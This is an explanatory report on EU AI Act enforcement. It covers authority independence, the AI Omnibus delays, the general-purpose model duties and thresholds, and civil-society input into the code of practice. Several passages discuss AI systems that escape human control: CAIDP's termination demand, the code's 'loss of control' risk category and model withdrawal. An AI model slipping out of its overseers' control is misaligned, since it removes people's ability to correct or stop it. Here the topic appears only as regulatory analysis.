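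On 25 June 2024, the consumer organisation BEUC sent the Commission a letter, *Need for independent national market surveillance authorities under the AI Act* (2024), on behalf of 34 civil society groups, including CAIDP Europe. The signatories objected that some of the first authorities were under political control or dependent on the government. They cited Denmark's Agency for Digital Government as an example, because it also carries out the government's policy of digitalising the public sector. They also criticised Italy's choice of its digital and cybersecurity agencies. They asked the Commission to state that no government may give instructions to an authority that enforces the Act.

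Caunes supported the letter in CAIDP Europe's *Call for independent national market surveillance authorities under the AI Act*. She welcomed the efforts to set up supervision quickly but said that effective enforcement required "the complete independence" of the authorities. CAIDP Europe added that the authorities must be independent of the market as well as the state, and that failure to ensure this could lead to cases before the Court of Justice.

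The legal argument is less certain than CAIDP Europe suggests. Article 70 of the Act requires authorities to act "independently, impartially and without bias". The phrase "complete independence" comes from data protection law, where the Court has interpreted it strictly. The Court has not yet decided whether the AI Act sets the same standard.

Data protection authorities are plausible candidates because they already have to meet that standard. The EU's data protection regulator, the EDPS (2026), supervises AI in the EU institutions, and many early commentators took this as a model for the member states, but governments made different choices. CAIDP Europe warned that the additional role could damage the independence of data protection authorities and lead to uneven enforcement across Europe.

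### What the AI Omnibus changed

The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus in November 2025, and negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. The rules for uses in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The legislators said they delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

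The delay covers Article 27, so none of the three users in the example owes a FRIA yet, and some may never owe one. If the scoring software is on the market before December 2027, the bank has no duty under the high-risk rules unless the software's design changes significantly after that date. The welfare office must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change.

The Commission had also proposed to abolish the registration duty for providers that exempt themselves under Article 6(3). The legislators kept the duty, and providers must still state which of the four conditions they rely on, but they no longer have to summarise their reasons or list the countries where they sell the system. EDRi's *Open Letter* (2026) had objected that this information was readily available, so leaving it out would complicate oversight rather than simplify it. After the deal, EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis*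 (2026) welcomed the decision to keep the duty but warned that systems would be harder to track across member states.

This registration duty has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because Article 49 is outside the sections that the Omnibus delayed. But the rules that classify systems under Annex III do not apply until December 2027. Until then, a provider has no high-risk classification from which to exempt itself, so the most plausible reading is that it does not have to register.

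Several other changes matter for rights. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently, but now they must support that understanding. More of them are allowed to process sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity, if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Machinery now falls largely under its own product law. Bodies that protect fundamental rights must now go through the market surveillance authority to request documents under the Act, although they keep any powers they have under other laws to ask companies directly. The authority's independence therefore matters more than it did when Caunes called for it.

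ECNL's *AI Omnibus* (2026) acknowledged that the legislators had rejected some of the most dangerous proposals but argued that the law still weakened protection. In *EU: AI Omnibus deal*, Amnesty International and eight other organisations asked Parliament and the governments to reject the Omnibus. Neither CAIDP nor Digihumanism was among them, and Caunes has made no known public comment on the Omnibus.

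## General-purpose AI models and who supervises them

The rules for high-risk systems depend on what a system is for, but the same general-purpose AI model can write poems, summarise patients' records and rank job applicants. Kaminski (2026) describes the core of the AI Act as product safety law for predictive systems, and says legislators later added provisions on general-purpose AI that depart from this framework. CAIDP asked the negotiators to regulate general-purpose AI and to require operators to terminate systems no longer under human control. The final Act regulates general-purpose models but contains no general duty to terminate such systems.

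### Why the first draft missed these models

The Commission's 2021 draft put most duties on the provider of a system intended for a high-risk use. In *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"*, Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues (2023) explained that this in effect exempted companies that offered a model with no particular use in mind. A start-up that built a recruitment tool on another company's model would have been responsible for the quality of the training data, even though only the model's developer knew what it contained. According to the legal analysis *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, the draft merely expected suppliers of pre-trained models to cooperate with the companies that used them.

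The Council's December 2022 position extended some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems and left the details to the Commission. But developers could avoid these requirements by excluding all high-risk uses in their instructions, unless they had good reason to expect misuse. Gebru and colleagues called this a loophole because it passed responsibility to smaller firms that could not inspect the model. They added that some faults, such as bias or memorised personal data, persist across all uses of the model, so only its developer can correct them.

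Parliament went further in June 2023. Its Article 28b required developers of foundation models to work with independent experts to identify and reduce foreseeable harm from their models to people's health, safety and rights, to the environment, and to democracy and the rule of law.

CAIDP gave the subject one line in its trilogue list, "Regulate General Purpose AI (GPAI) systems", and did not specify any duties.

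### The duty to terminate a system

CAIDP's demand for a termination duty probably comes from The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a declaration by a civil society coalition. Under its last principle, an institution has an "affirmative obligation to terminate the system" if humans can no longer control its AI. The explanatory memorandum calls this the "ultimate statement of accountability". An earlier draft from EPIC, a privacy group in Washington, applied the duty to an institution that "will lose control" of its system.

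Marc Rotenberg led EPIC before he founded CAIDP. In October 2018, he and EPIC (2018) presented the Guidelines to the US government. CAIDP also lists them among the reference texts for its AI and Democratic Values Index, which Caunes edited. CAIDP does not state where it got the demand, but these links and the similar wording leave little doubt that it came from the Guidelines.

Several articles of the Act come close to it:

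- Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that a person can interrupt them with a "stop" button or a similar procedure.
- Article 20 requires a provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a high-risk system that breaks the rules.
- Article 26 requires a deployer to suspend a high-risk system if it has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.
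- Article 93 lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model.

A hospital that lost control of a high-risk diagnostic system would almost certainly have to suspend it under Article 26. Unlike in CAIDP's demand, loss of control alone does not trigger this duty, and the duty covers only high-risk systems. The AI Omnibus has also postponed Articles 14, 20 and 26 along with the other high-risk rules.

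### The dispute of November 2023

By autumn 2023 the negotiators were discussing a tiered scheme with stricter duties for more powerful models. On 18 November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper that opposed the scheme and proposed what they called "mandatory self-regulation" through a code of conduct. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, developers would have published technical information about their models, including intended uses and the results of bias studies. Authorities could have imposed sanctions only after repeated breaches.

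The three governments argued that the risks come from how AI systems are used rather than from the technology itself. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributed their change of position to pressure from domestic AI developers. In *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, Meyer (2023) pointed to the German government's support for Aleph Alpha and to the French company Mistral, where a former digital minister ran the lobbying.

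The German AI Association (2023), arguing for the industry, feared that compliance costs and the disclosure of trade secrets would put European developers at a disadvantage. It considered computing power too inflexible a measure of a model's capability. But it also represented companies that build products on other firms' models, and it admitted that these companies need documentation from the developers to manage their liability risk. This concession weakens the argument for regulating applications alone.

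Parliament's negotiators refused to leave the models out of the law. Axel Voss, a German member, replied that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, which was what Parliament wanted. In *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, the law professor Philipp Hacker (2023) argued for binding rules on economic grounds, because correcting an error once in the model costs less than correcting it in a thousand products. He cited an estimate that compliance would add about 1 per cent to the development costs of fairly advanced models.

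On 28 November, the Spanish presidency offered the governments a compromise, set out in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). It kept binding duties for all general-purpose models, added more for those with "systemic risk", and let developers use codes of practice to show that they complied. The final deal has the same structure. France, Germany and Italy got a code, but as a way to meet legal duties rather than replace them.

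Caunes made no known statement on this dispute. The letter she signed on 8 December concerned policing and national security. CAIDP met members of Parliament's internal market committee on 2 November, before the three governments circulated their paper, but has not published what they discussed. CAIDP's list of publications includes no statement on the dispute, but it also omits the trilogue demands, so CAIDP may have taken a position that is no longer easy to find.

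### What Articles 51 to 55 require

Article 53 applies to providers of all general-purpose models. They must document how they trained and tested the model, and give the AI Office this information on request. They must also explain the model's capabilities and limits to companies that build on it. Providers of open-source models are exempt from these two duties unless the model poses a systemic risk. All providers must adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU.

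Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. Their providers must:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it behave harmfully;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

Under Article 51, a general-purpose AI model is classified as having systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic computer calculations. The presidency's compromise had proposed 10^26, so the final threshold covers more models.

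A common way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of parameters in a model (the values that training adjusts) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data, then by six. The table shows this estimate for two invented language models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 400 billion |
| Training tokens | 15 trillion | 15 trillion |
| Estimated operations | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
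| Above 10^25? | No | Yes |
| Duties under Article 53 | Yes | Yes |
| Duties under Article 55 | No, unless the Commission designates it | Yes |

Model B's provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. Under Article 52, the provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate Model A as posing systemic risk, for example because of its capabilities or its number of users.

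Hacker considered the threshold too high. In December 2023 he thought only GPT-4, perhaps Gemini and one or two others exceeded it, while GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard did not. He proposed 10^24, which would have included both models in the table. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* raises the separate problem that a fixed number becomes a worse guide to capability as developers learn to get more out of smaller models. The Commission can amend the threshold for this reason.

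### CAIDP Europe and the AI Office

The Commission established the AI Office in January 2024. CAIDP Europe welcomed the office's timely creation but regretted the "opacity" around it. In mid-2024, CAIDP Europe compared the office with the Commission's existing departments and concluded that it was a slight adaptation of the directorate for AI and digital industry.

CAIDP Europe's questions were mostly about who would protect fundamental rights. The Commission had not clarified what its justice department, which is responsible for these rights, would contribute, or how the AI Office would coordinate with the bodies that enforce the EU's laws on online platforms and digital markets. CAIDP Europe also warned that a risk assessment must not make a violation of fundamental rights permissible. Otherwise, a company could record a violation as a risk, reduce it somewhat and continue.

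The analysis also recommended free public access to the technical standards for the Act, on the grounds that citizens need the standards to check whether products, and the standards themselves, comply with the Act. It cited a Court of Justice judgment of 5 March 2024 on access to harmonised standards. Caunes headed CAIDP Europe at the time, but the analysis names no author.

### CAIDP's comments on the code of practice

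The Act sets out the duties of model providers in general terms, and a code of practice explains how to meet them. Torchio and Goodger (2025) explain in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* that the code is meant to help companies comply while other bodies develop technical standards. Independent experts wrote the code in four working groups, and CAIDP took part in three of them.

CAIDP commented on all three drafts. On the first, from November 2024, it asked the drafters to recognise "fundamental rights violations at scale" as a systemic risk. It also wanted accredited evaluators with no conflicts of interest, and risk assessments of all general-purpose models before deployment. In the second draft, it counted 30 uses of phrases like "are encouraged" and asked for firm commitments and public risk assessments.

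By contrast, the third draft, of March 2025, listed large-scale discrimination only among risks that providers might choose to consider. The first two had treated it as a systemic risk, according to *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn* (Meyer, 2025). CAIDP called the change "UNACCEPTABLE" and objected that the requirements "move further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act". It also complained that providers had to disclose only their contact details to the public.

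The Act supports the complaint about rights more firmly than the one about public disclosure. Article 3(65) expressly includes harm to fundamental rights in its definition of systemic risk, whereas Article 53 requires providers to publish only the summary of training content. CAIDP instead relied on Article 56(4), which concerns the code's objectives and the interests of affected people. Members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act also protested that they had never meant assessing these risks to be voluntary.

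The drafters replied that other parts of the Act, data protection law and the Digital Services Act could deal better with risks to rights. CDT disputed this in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), arguing that existing law does not cover the rights risks that come from the models themselves. Article 3(65) gives the drafters some support, because it requires a systemic risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and small models discriminate too. But a powerful model used by thousands of companies can spread the same bias much further, and the definition also mentions harm that spreads "at scale".

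Companies were pressing for fewer commitments. Slaughter and May, a law firm, noted that several large providers had said they would not sign the previous version, and that industry bodies still objected to the third. Because the code is voluntary, the drafters needed companies to accept it.

The final code of 10 July 2025 gave CAIDP part of what it wanted.

| CAIDP's demand | Final code | Outcome |
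|---|---|---|
| Treat rights violations at scale as a systemic risk | Providers must consider risks to fundamental rights, but these are not among the four risks they must always assess | Partly met |
| Independent, accredited evaluators | Outside evaluators for models with systemic risk, with exceptions; no accreditation | Partly met |
| Publish risk assessments | Summaries, if needed to assess or mitigate systemic risks | Partly met |
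| Assess all general-purpose models before deployment | Only models with systemic risk | Refused |

Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. A provider may skip outside evaluation if its model is as safe as one already assessed, or if it cannot find qualified evaluators. The provider must also look for possible risks to rights, but it decides for itself whether any of them is systemic. This is stricter than the third draft but weaker than what CAIDP had asked for.

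The code also comes closer than the Act to CAIDP's termination duty. If a provider finds the risk of losing control of a model unacceptable, it must take appropriate measures, which can include withdrawing the model.

CAIDP submitted the comments in its own name, and its announcements list no author or signatory. There is no known evidence that Caunes signed or led them, and it is unclear whether she still headed CAIDP Europe in March 2025.

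### Enforcement in late 2026

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic committed to signing the code, but Meta refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. Meta must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it does.

The duties on providers of general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025, although providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Through the AI Office, it can demand documents and test models itself. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

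The AI Omnibus gave the office further powers. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* reports that the office now also supervises AI systems embedded in very large online platforms and search engines, along with certain systems built on general-purpose models. National authorities still supervise AI used in law enforcement, border management, the courts and financial institutions.

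In 2024 Caunes called for the "complete independence" of the national authorities. The AI Office lacks that kind of independence because it is part of the Commission's digital department and follows the Commission's internal procedures. In its analysis of the office, CAIDP Europe did not call for such independence.
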